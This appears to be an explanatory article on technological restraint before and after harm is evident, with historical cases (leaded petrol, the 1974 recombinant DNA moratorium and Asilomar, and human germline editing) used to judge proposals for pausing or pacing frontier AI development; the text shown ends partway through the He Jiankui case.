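# Restraining a technology before or after its harms are evident: historical cases and what they suggest about an AI pause

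## What is the difference between restraint before harm and restraint after it?

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, test or use a technology, or to do so only within limits, even though someone has the ability and a reason to go further. Governments have restricted weapons tests, scientists have held back from their own experiments, and companies have taken products off sale. Some of these decisions came while the harm was still a prediction, others only after people had fallen ill or died. Restraint became a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2026, when the heads of the leading companies said that work on frontier AI, the most capable models in existence, should slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories came out in favor of a slower pace within nine hours. The gravest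 harms they fear have not happened, so anyone judging how their call might fare has to look at earlier ones.

The last clause of the definition excludes technologies that nobody thought of building. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collected technologies that societies delayed or dropped, and some of them fail this test. Weavers went some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody saw the opportunity. Other cases clearly pass. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and governments abandoned most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. Maas also warns that such cases are easy to miss, because unbuilt weapons get less attention than existing ones and observers tend to assume afterwards that they would never have worked.

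Maas uses "restraint" only for an indefinite decision. A broader definition that includes temporary halts and conditional permission better fits what people have proposed for AI.

### Four forms

A moratorium is a temporary halt to specified activities, voluntary or legally binding. "Pause" means the same thing in debates about AI. Molecular biologists adopted a moratorium in 1974 on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. A permanent ban has no end date, though a legislature can repeal it. US law, for example, has banned the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles since 1996. Permission under safety conditions lets an activity continue as long as the people doing it follow rules, such as a limit on the dose of an additive.

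Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI models without halting it. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, which they said the world lacks. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the proposals company heads made two months later depend on rivals acting together and, to some extent, on regulation. Pacing is probably the hardest of the four forms to check, because everyone keeps working and the parties have to agree on how fast is too fast.

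### Three evidence stages and three dates

The obvious way to sort these decisions is by whether they came before or after the harm. Anticipatory restraint comes while the harm is a prediction, reactive restraint after an injury or a crisis. But a lot can lie between a theory and a casualty, and a two-way split hides it. Three evidence stages do better:

- **Conjecture:** someone has proposed a mechanism by which the technology would do damage, and nobody has yet observed its effects.
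- **Precursor:** someone has measured a warning effect, or a near miss has occurred, but the harm itself has not arrived.
- **Injury:** people or the environment have suffered the harm.

A decision's stage depends on what the people making it knew at the time. A conjecture that science later confirmed was still a conjecture when they acted on it. The before/after division does not fit the middle stage, when people have evidence of a harm that nobody has suffered yet. This makes the ozone treaties hard to classify, though most accounts treat them as reactions to harm.

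The stage also depends on which harm is being considered. Deaths among factory workers are injury-stage evidence of danger in the factory, but at most a precursor of harm to the public.

To classify a case as restraint before or after harm, a historian needs three dates: the first credible warning, the first measured effect or injury, and the first binding limit. Without the first, we can't tell how long people had a chance to act. Without the second, we can't tell whether a slow response was to a suspected harm or a documented one. The third has to be the date of a binding limit so that a promise isn't counted as an enforceable rule.

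Almost every technology has had someone predict disaster, so a warning should have to meet some test to count as credible. A reasonable test is that it came from someone with relevant knowledge, named a mechanism and reached people who could act, whether or not they listened. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes a public at risk of going numb from the number of warnings since 1945. It also notes that Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, perhaps the most famous technological warning, helped start a race to build one.

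### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting until harms are evident improves the evidence, but the technology keeps developing in the meantime. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

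Between a technology's introduction and clear evidence of its harms, investment, users and dependence grow, making the technology harder to limit. This process is called entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses its politics. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct efforts to control it.

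Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. Collingridge distrusted foresight and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and he found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure all raise it. Competition adds to the problem because rivals concentrate on optimising one path and stop looking at others. On this view, a regulator facing a young technology should ask how expensive it would be to stop rather than guess whether it will do harm.

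The dilemma assumes that knowledge and entrenchment grow together, but they need not. Genus and Stirling discuss a critic who finds the split between early and late too simple and looks for a chance to steer the technology midway through its development. If a precursor of the harm appears while the industry is still small, people have both evidence and control for a time, but they may never have both if the industry grows faster than the evidence.

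### Four yardsticks

Four questions help to judge a limit once someone has adopted it. Did the actors comply, including those who had the most to gain from carrying on while others held back? How long did the limit last? Did it reduce the harm? And what did people lose, counting both the benefits they gave up and the price of any substitute?

The question about harm is much harder to answer than the others, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the limit. Comparing harm before and after the limit isn't enough, since something else may have changed at the same time, or the harm may already have been declining. With anticipatory restraint, there is often no earlier harm to compare with. If scientists halt an experiment and no disaster follows, either the halt prevented one or the experiment would have done little or no harm anyway, and the historical record looks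 the same in both cases.

### A worked example: leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. The first credible warning came in October 1922, when the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets and that early production had already caused several very serious poisonings (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*). A division director at the Service opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that nobody had collected any experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

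Seven workers died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, but nobody outside the companies connected the deaths (Kovarik 2005, *ETHYL*). In late October 1924, the lead additive killed five of the 49 workers in a Standard Oil unit at Bayway, New Jersey, and caused tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms in 35 others. The story made front pages, and New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places banned the sale of leaded petrol. On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington, and at the end of it the Ethyl Corporation, the companies' joint venture, announced that it was suspending production and sales.

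The halt lasted a little over nine months. *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) describes the committee's task as judging the hazard in "the retail distribution and general use" of the fuel. The seven experts had seven months and a study of 252 men. The men were drivers and garage workers, some exposed to leaded petrol and some not, and a comparison group from dusty lead plants. The study found some damaged red blood cells and slight storage of lead, but no obvious clinical poisoning. The committee saw no good grounds for a ban, provided that regulations governed distribution and use. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating, but the government did not. The Public Health Service recommended a ceiling of 3 cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon, Ethyl agreed,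 and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

The three dates look different depending on which harm one asks about:

| | Harm to workers making the additive | Harm to the public from exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | October 1922 | October 1922 |
| First measured effect or injury | Poisonings by October 1922, deaths from September 1923 | Blood changes and stored lead in drivers and garage workers, 1925 |
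| First binding limit | New Jersey closes the Bayway plant, November 1924 | Local sales bans from autumn 1924, all temporary; national phase-down rule, 1973 |

The restraint that protected workers was ordinary reactive restraint. The city and state bans were also prompted by workers' deaths, but they were anticipatory as protection for the public because no one had yet measured an effect of exhaust on people. The deaths had proved that making the additive was dangerous, which the companies could address with better discipline and safer plants, but not that breathing near traffic was dangerous. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead, said at the conference that one could control conditions in a factory, and asked how anyone would control the whole country.

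Visible injury alone did not bring lasting restraint, partly because most public health professionals of the time thought it unfair to ban a useful product without definite proof, and many people expected oil to run short. The evidence was also worse than it needed to be. Emery Hayhurst, a respected health official, argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings if the fuel were dangerous. Few people knew that he was also a consultant to Ethyl. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes this kind of reasoning as mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". The companies also insisted that there was no substitute, although Kovarik shows that alcohol and benzene blends were already in commercial use and that General Motors had studied them.

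After 1926 the industry paid for nearly all research on the health effects of leaded gasoline. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, dominated the field for four decades, and Collingridge cited the episode as an example of what can go wrong when a few experts control a subject. The episode also complicates the dilemma he described, because entrenchment held back the knowledge that is supposed to come as a technology ages.

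Independent scientists broke that hold in the 1960s, and in 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual cut in the lead content of petrol. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges threw the rule out, but in 1976 the full appeals court restored it, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. More than fifty years after Bayway, the legal argument was still about whether to act on a prediction. Most high-income countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), but 117 countries still used it in 2002. Algeria, the last, stopped selling it for road vehicles in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's letter.

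Average blood lead in US children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The American health limit on lead in petrol does not explain all of this fall. From 1975 carmakers fitted catalytic converters to meet separate limits on exhaust gases, and lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so much of the lead would have disappeared anyway as old cars wore out. But this was slow, and 40% of the petrol sold in 1985 was still leaded. The EPA then cut the permitted lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 within about six months. The health limit probably brought the decline forward by some years. It also guarded against lead's return if someone invented a converter without platinum, a possibility that worried the agency's medical officers at the time, according to Needleman and Gee.

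Industry exaggerated the cost of removing lead from gasoline. A 1973 industry advertisement likened it to pouring a million barrels of oil a day down a manhole, while the EPA estimated 30,000 barrels a day. By 1996 the World Bank put the savings in health care at more than ten times the cost of switching.

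## What did the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 stop, and what followed?

In 1974, molecular biologists stopped two kinds of their own experiments although nobody had fallen ill, whereas leaded petrol sales were halted only after workers had died. The biologists' halt lasted about seven months. The rules that replaced it lasted much longer and caused most of the problems.

### How gene splicing works

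Bacteria make proteins called restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves a short "sticky" tail on each piece. Because all these tails match, a biologist can mix pieces of frog and bacterial DNA, let them stick together and seal the joins with another enzyme to make recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, worked out this simple method with Ronald Davis in 1972.

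Biologists need a carrier, or vector, to copy a spliced gene. A common one is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. In gene cloning, the biologist splices the gene into a plasmid and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which passes copies to its descendants every time it divides. If the gene also works in the bacteria, they make the protein it codes for, which is how drug companies now produce insulin. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which biologists knew better than any other bacterium. It was also an awkward choice, because strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria there.

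### From a phone call to a public letter

On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object to one of his experiments. Mertz, who had been taking a course Pollack taught, had told the class that she planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Pollack did not want anyone growing its genes in a bacterium that lives in people. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the dispute.

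Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and suspended the work within months. Mertz dropped it too. In 1972 she made hybrid molecules that could in theory multiply in both bacteria and mammalian cells. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried them in *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised them instead. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that this private restraint gave Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco an opening. They cloned genes in 1973 using plasmids rather than viruses, and later got the patent.

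In January 1973 Berg gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to review the evidence on tumour viruses. They found no case of human cancer caused by a known virus. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. But when Berg had his own laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40, all of them had been exposed, though none was ill. On the scale of evidence stages, the harm was still a conjecture, but the tests showed that a virus had spread from the bench to the people working there.

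Alarm spread more widely that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire. Boyer told the audience that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards, and on the last morning the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a study committee. The Academy chose Berg to lead it. By the time his committee met in April 1974, another of his students, John Morrow, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to clone frog DNA in *E. coli*, and it was beginning to look as if scientists really could combine any DNA.

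### What the letter stopped

The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading:

- **Type 1:** building new self-replicating plasmids that might give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxin production that their strains do not already carry. This type also included plasmids that combine resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already exist in nature.
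- **Type 2:** linking all or part of the DNA of cancer-causing or other animal viruses to self-replicating DNA, such as bacterial plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

The signatories asked their colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria, so experiments like Morrow's could continue. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the moratorium something close to an end date.

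The eleven signers wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and few experimental data existed. They accepted that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile work. Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, all signed, so some of the people asking for the halt were among those who stood to gain most from the experiments.

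The evidence that scientists complied is mostly their own word, as nobody inspected their laboratories. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop the Type 1 experiments he was already doing. Fredrickson writes as though everyone stopped. A smaller arrangement from the same period is a reason for some caution. The NIH had begun to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a safety agreement, and a number of them broke it. The 1974 halt was probably easier to honour because it was short, anyone who broke it would have had trouble publishing the results, and the field was small. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this work then, which made it possible to keep things more or less under control.

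### Asilomar replaces the halt with rules

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, roughly 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Berg had chosen the guests. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the meeting and, by Yi's account, ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses.

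For three days the participants tried to rank dangers that nobody had measured. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, championed the most useful idea, "biological containment", which meant working with bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory instead of relying only on sealed rooms. Some of the virus specialists stayed up that night and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning. This was the closest the field came to a substitute, since weakened bacteria would allow most of the research with much less of the supposed risk.

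On the last evening a panel of lawyers frightened the audience. One of them, Roger Dworkin, explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists and said that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that the scientists became more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly, by show of hands, that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

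In the published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment and matched them to the estimated risk of the experiment:

| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
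| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from animal viruses, or uncharacterised DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria and vectors that grow poorly elsewhere |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested crippled hosts |

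Each containment level added to the precautions of the level below. Some experiments remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. Berg and colleagues called the levels interim and expected to raise or lower them. They admitted that biologists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether added DNA would help or hinder their survival.

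### The NIH guidelines, Cambridge and Congress

The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and renamed the four physical containment levels P1 to P4. They were not law, but researchers who ignored them risked losing their grants. If that risk made the rules binding, the first binding limit came about four or five years after Pollack's call, before anyone had measured any effect.

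Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for the research they funded. Private companies still did not have to follow them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most chose to comply.

In the same month, a dispute began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the dispute from a newspaper story. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how Vellucci turned a question of research policy into one of public health. He asked why such work should go on in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and what would go down the drains. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January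 1977 the board recommended the NIH rules with extra restrictions and health monitoring. The city adopted these recommendations in an ordinance that also banned P4 work.

Biologists complained bitterly. David Baltimore told MIT's provost that Cambridge was forbidding research that the NIH allowed. Harvard scientists had to borrow bench space elsewhere while their laboratory was under construction, and Walter Gilbert took crucial cloning experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research establishment.

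Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a complete moratorium until someone had assessed the risks. Scientists and their societies lobbied hard against them. Two of the bills got through committee, but none reached the floor of either house. A milder bill in 1980 would have required companies and others not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but it also failed to pass.

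### Measuring the danger

Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines, admitted that they were out of date within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regrets that the molecular biologists who drafted them did not consult more experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely it was that anyone could turn *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, into an epidemic germ. K-12 came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had been kept in laboratories ever since. After a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the old and new evidence in June 1977, specialists stopped treating the possibility of an epidemic strain of K-12 as a serious hazard.

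A direct test of the original fear was harder to arrange, because it required the kind of experiment that the 1974 letter had told everyone to avoid. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH proposed splicing DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can give them tumours, into *E. coli*. They would then give the bacteria to mice and see whether the animals caught the virus. Opponents sued to block the study, but in March 1978 a federal court refused. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected.

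Interpreting that result requires knowing how infectious polyoma DNA is without a bacterium around it. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, injected bare viral DNA into mice and found it 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at starting an infection. It was still potent, with an average infective dose between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. But mice that ate micrograms of it, at least a thousand times as much, stayed healthy. This is reassuring about the gut, the route that had worried Pollack. These experiments tested only one virus in rodents, though, and had no bearing on a bacterium that carries a toxin gene.

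Basic research also removed the worry that bacteria would make working proteins from animal genes that accidentally got into them. In the late 1970s biologists discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria lack the machinery to edit introns out, so they would usually fail to make a working protein from a natural animal gene.

The NIH guidelines changed slowly in response to new evidence. Fredrickson had not written a procedure for revising them, and lawsuits, environmental paperwork and public hearings kept them almost unchanged for two and a half years. The revision of December 1978 exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and added a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 the NIH reduced the physical containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. It lowered more requirements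 that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research almost entirely. Baltimore and a colleague wanted to make all the guidelines voluntary, but the advisory committee refused, and in April 1982 the NIH kept them mandatory for the institutions it funded.

### Compliance, duration, harm and cost

Compliance was good at first but got worse as money arrived. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned rat insulin genes with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for about another month, and eventually destroyed them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory then wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The breach was defection under competitive pressure, although the researcher had wrongly believed he was allowed to use the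 plasmid, and nobody was hurt.

Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded in 1976, found a legal way around the NIH's strictest rules. Those rules existed because natural animal DNA might carry unknown viral genes. Genentech's partners instead built the insulin gene from chemicals, so it contained nothing unknown, and the company had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar, another laboratory might have done this first.

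The halt lasted seven months, and the rules stayed strict until the end of 1978. Parts of the scheme remain in the NIH guidelines today.

There is better evidence about whether these measures reduced harm than there is for most anticipatory restraint, because the NIH lifted most of the restrictions and scientists went on to do the experiments on an enormous scale. The epidemics and cancers that people feared in 1974 did not follow, so the halt probably prevented little or no harm from ordinary cloning in E. coli K-12. The later record is weaker evidence about toxin genes and dangerous pathogens, where the controls stayed tighter. Later experimenters also had better safety habits than their predecessors, who had pipetted virus cultures by mouth.

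Researchers mostly lost time, convenience and credit. A few laboratories stopped work for months, others waited years for suitable rooms, and Berg's group lost its lead. No patients lost a treatment, because none existed yet, and bacteria were producing human insulin only four years after the letter. Commercial development hardly paused. Stanford applied for its patent on gene splicing in November 1974, four months into the moratorium, so the technology was already becoming entrenched while scientists were still deciding whether to resume.

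### Foresight, or scientists protecting themselves?

Favourable accounts of Asilomar are still common. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it "a remarkable success story", though they concede that the fears now appear greatly overstated. They credit the participants with proceeding cautiously, relaxing the rules as they learned more, and making way for insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops.

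Historians have been harder on the conference. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who sat on the Cambridge review board, criticised the organisers in his 1982 history for reducing a social question to a technical one. They had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but he wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the halt to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Susan Wright argued in her 1994 history that because Congress passed no law, scientists kept control of the rules and industry stayed outside them.

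There is good evidence that this was partly intentional. Baltimore told an MIT audience in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to the campaign group GMWatch. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the ethics of gene editing, quotes Berg as later writing that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". A few weeks before the conference, Berg also learned of Stanford's patent application. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says Berg was horrified, and points out that if the news had spread, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich.

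But self-protection doesn't explain why scientists first held back. When Mertz and Berg gave up their experiment in 1971, to their own disadvantage, no legislator was threatening them. And a group that only wanted to keep the government away would not have held a press conference to announce that its own research might be dangerous. The scientists' motive seems to have changed over time. Fear of an accident produced the halt, but by the last night at Asilomar, fear of outside regulation was a major reason the agreement held. By 1977, when scientists were lobbying against the bills in Congress, fear of regulation was probably the stronger motive.

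That second fear was exaggerated as well. When Cambridge residents got to decide, they adopted the scientists' own rules with some additions. Scheffler shows that biotechnology companies later came to prefer having such rules in place. Biogen, a firm Gilbert helped to found, set up in Cambridge in 1980 partly because the city had already had its dispute over the research, and no citizens came to object when the firm applied to expand in 1982. Another company gave up on a site in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, after an alderman asked the scientists behind it how they expected his city to feel about something that had frightened scientists like them only five years before.

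Hurlbut (2025) argues more broadly in *Taking responsibility* that scientific self-regulation of this kind secures public acquiescence for a while but creates "reactive distrust" in the long run. Somerville fits that description, but judging by Cambridge, the distrust was fairly easy to overcome once people outside science had some power over the result.

A more serious weakness is that Baltimore ruled out discussion of some subjects in 1975, including biological weapons. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The participants planned carefully for accidents but assumed that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had dealt with deliberate misuse, although the treaty has no provisions for verification. The NIH committee also relied on the treaty in June 1982, when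 it decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons.

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and they still disagreed about what had happened there. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, who led the organisers, described three rival accounts in his welcome address: a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist exercise that shut other people out. The new meeting included far more young scientists, social scientists and participants from poorer countries than the first, and it ended with 27 separate statements instead of one set of rules. Like the first, it had gaps, and Cobb noticed that nobody debated the genetic modification of human embryos.

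### Was it a false alarm?

For ordinary cloning in E. coli K-12, the harm that the signatories feared turned out to be absent or slight. Stopping was still a reasonable precaution. In July 1974 they had a plausible mechanism for harm, almost no data, and proof from Berg's own staff that laboratory viruses got into people. They gave up some months of a narrow class of experiments to guard against a small chance of a self-spreading accident, and they withdrew the pause when they had a better precaution.

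The restrictions from 1976 to 1978 are harder to defend. By the middle of 1977 the NIH had good grounds for relaxing the rules, but it took another eighteen months to do so because nobody had planned for the possibility that the danger would shrink. Some of the reassuring evidence was available even earlier. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. He also asked the panel that had drafted the strictest rules to show by raising their hands who had experience of handling organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted that they had probably had too little.

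## Has the restraint on editing the human germline held?

The restraint has mostly held. As far as anyone knows, only one scientist has started pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, and nobody offers the procedure to patients. The reason is less clear. Scientists have appealed for restraint since 2015 and many governments have passed laws, but it is also true that few patients need the technique, it has a serious technical problem, and a good alternative exists.

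### What germline editing changes

Gene editing alters DNA at a chosen point in a living cell. With the usual tool, CRISPR-Cas9, a guide molecule finds a particular sequence and a protein cuts both strands of the DNA there. The cell repairs the cut, and a scientist can supply a template for the cell to copy.

Doctors already treat patients with CRISPR therapies such as Casgevy, which won US approval for sickle cell disease in 2023. These therapies alter somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so the patient's children probably won't inherit an error. Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or early embryos. If it works, every cell of the resulting child carries the edit, including those that will become eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants inherit the edit and any mistakes.

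Embryo editing is attractive partly because it could be much cheaper than gene therapy. Gene therapy routinely costs millions of dollars per patient, while one scientist who later co-founded an embryo-editing company estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

The worst technical problem is mosaicism. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, or edits different cells in different ways. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a good result from those cells is weak evidence about the rest.

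A laboratory can also edit an embryo, study it for a few days and destroy it, so that no child inherits the edit. Most calls for restraint, and most laws, concern putting an edited embryo into a womb, which is what "heritable genome editing" usually means.

### The calls of 2015

In March 2015 two groups of scientists published appeals a week apart. In the first, published in *Nature*, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues asked researchers to stop modifying human reproductive cells, even in the laboratory. Lanphier ran a company that was developing somatic treatments and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body. His group said it worried that a public outcry over embryos would damage that work.

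The second appeal, in *Science*, was less restrictive. Its eighteen signatories wanted to discourage any clinical use for the time being, but they encouraged laboratory research and asked for an international meeting. They included Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, and Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had led the recombinant DNA moratorium and took Asilomar as their model. The group had met in Napa, California, that January, and Hurlbut (2015), in *Limits of Responsibility*, notes that they called themselves "interested stakeholders".

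The broader request failed within weeks. In April, Junjiu Huang's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first paper on editing human embryos. The team had tried to repair the gene behind beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, in 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies because two sperm had fertilised each egg. Of the 54 embryos tested afterwards, CRISPR had cut the gene in 28, and only four carried the intended replacement. The researchers also found cuts in the wrong places and mosaic embryos. These results were warning signs of harms that had previously been conjecture, but other laboratories went on to publish embryo studies one after another, as the review *Genome Editing in Medicine* records.

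The American, British and Chinese academies organised the international meeting, which Baltimore chaired in Washington that December. In a statement reprinted as Thrasher, Baltimore and colleagues, *On Human Gene Editing*, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with clinical use until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. Research could continue as long as nobody used the modified cells to start a pregnancy. The organisers did not use the word "moratorium", and they said that scientists and the public should revisit the question regularly.

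According to a press report excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015), the academies had no regulatory power, but scientists in most or all countries seemed very likely to accept their moral authority. The report called the Chinese Academy of Sciences' participation a coup.

Over the next three years, expert bodies began to describe the circumstances in which heritable editing might be acceptable. The US National Academies' 2017 report would have allowed clinical trials, under strict oversight, for serious diseases where parents had no reasonable alternative. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* places that report among the earliest to cover the whole subject. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics also concluded in 2018 that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable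 in some circumstances. But *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a survey of the many statements that organisations had issued by 2018, found that most were expressly against heritable editing at that time and that few went as far as the US academies.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, just before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. He Jiankui had targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people are naturally missing 32 DNA letters from both copies of this gene and resist the most common strains of the virus. He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to give their children similar resistance.

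The editing did not give either twin the natural 32-letter deletion. Both had other changes whose effects nobody had studied in people. The editing disrupted both copies of the gene in one girl, but the other girl kept a working copy and so could probably still be infected. The data also showed signs of mosaicism.

Even a perfect edit would have been hard to justify. Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) recounts that scientists asked what unmet medical need the edit had served. There was very little, because clinics can already prevent a father from infecting his child by separating his sperm from the fluid that carries HIV. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development, and the Chinese authorities found that the team had forged its ethics approval.

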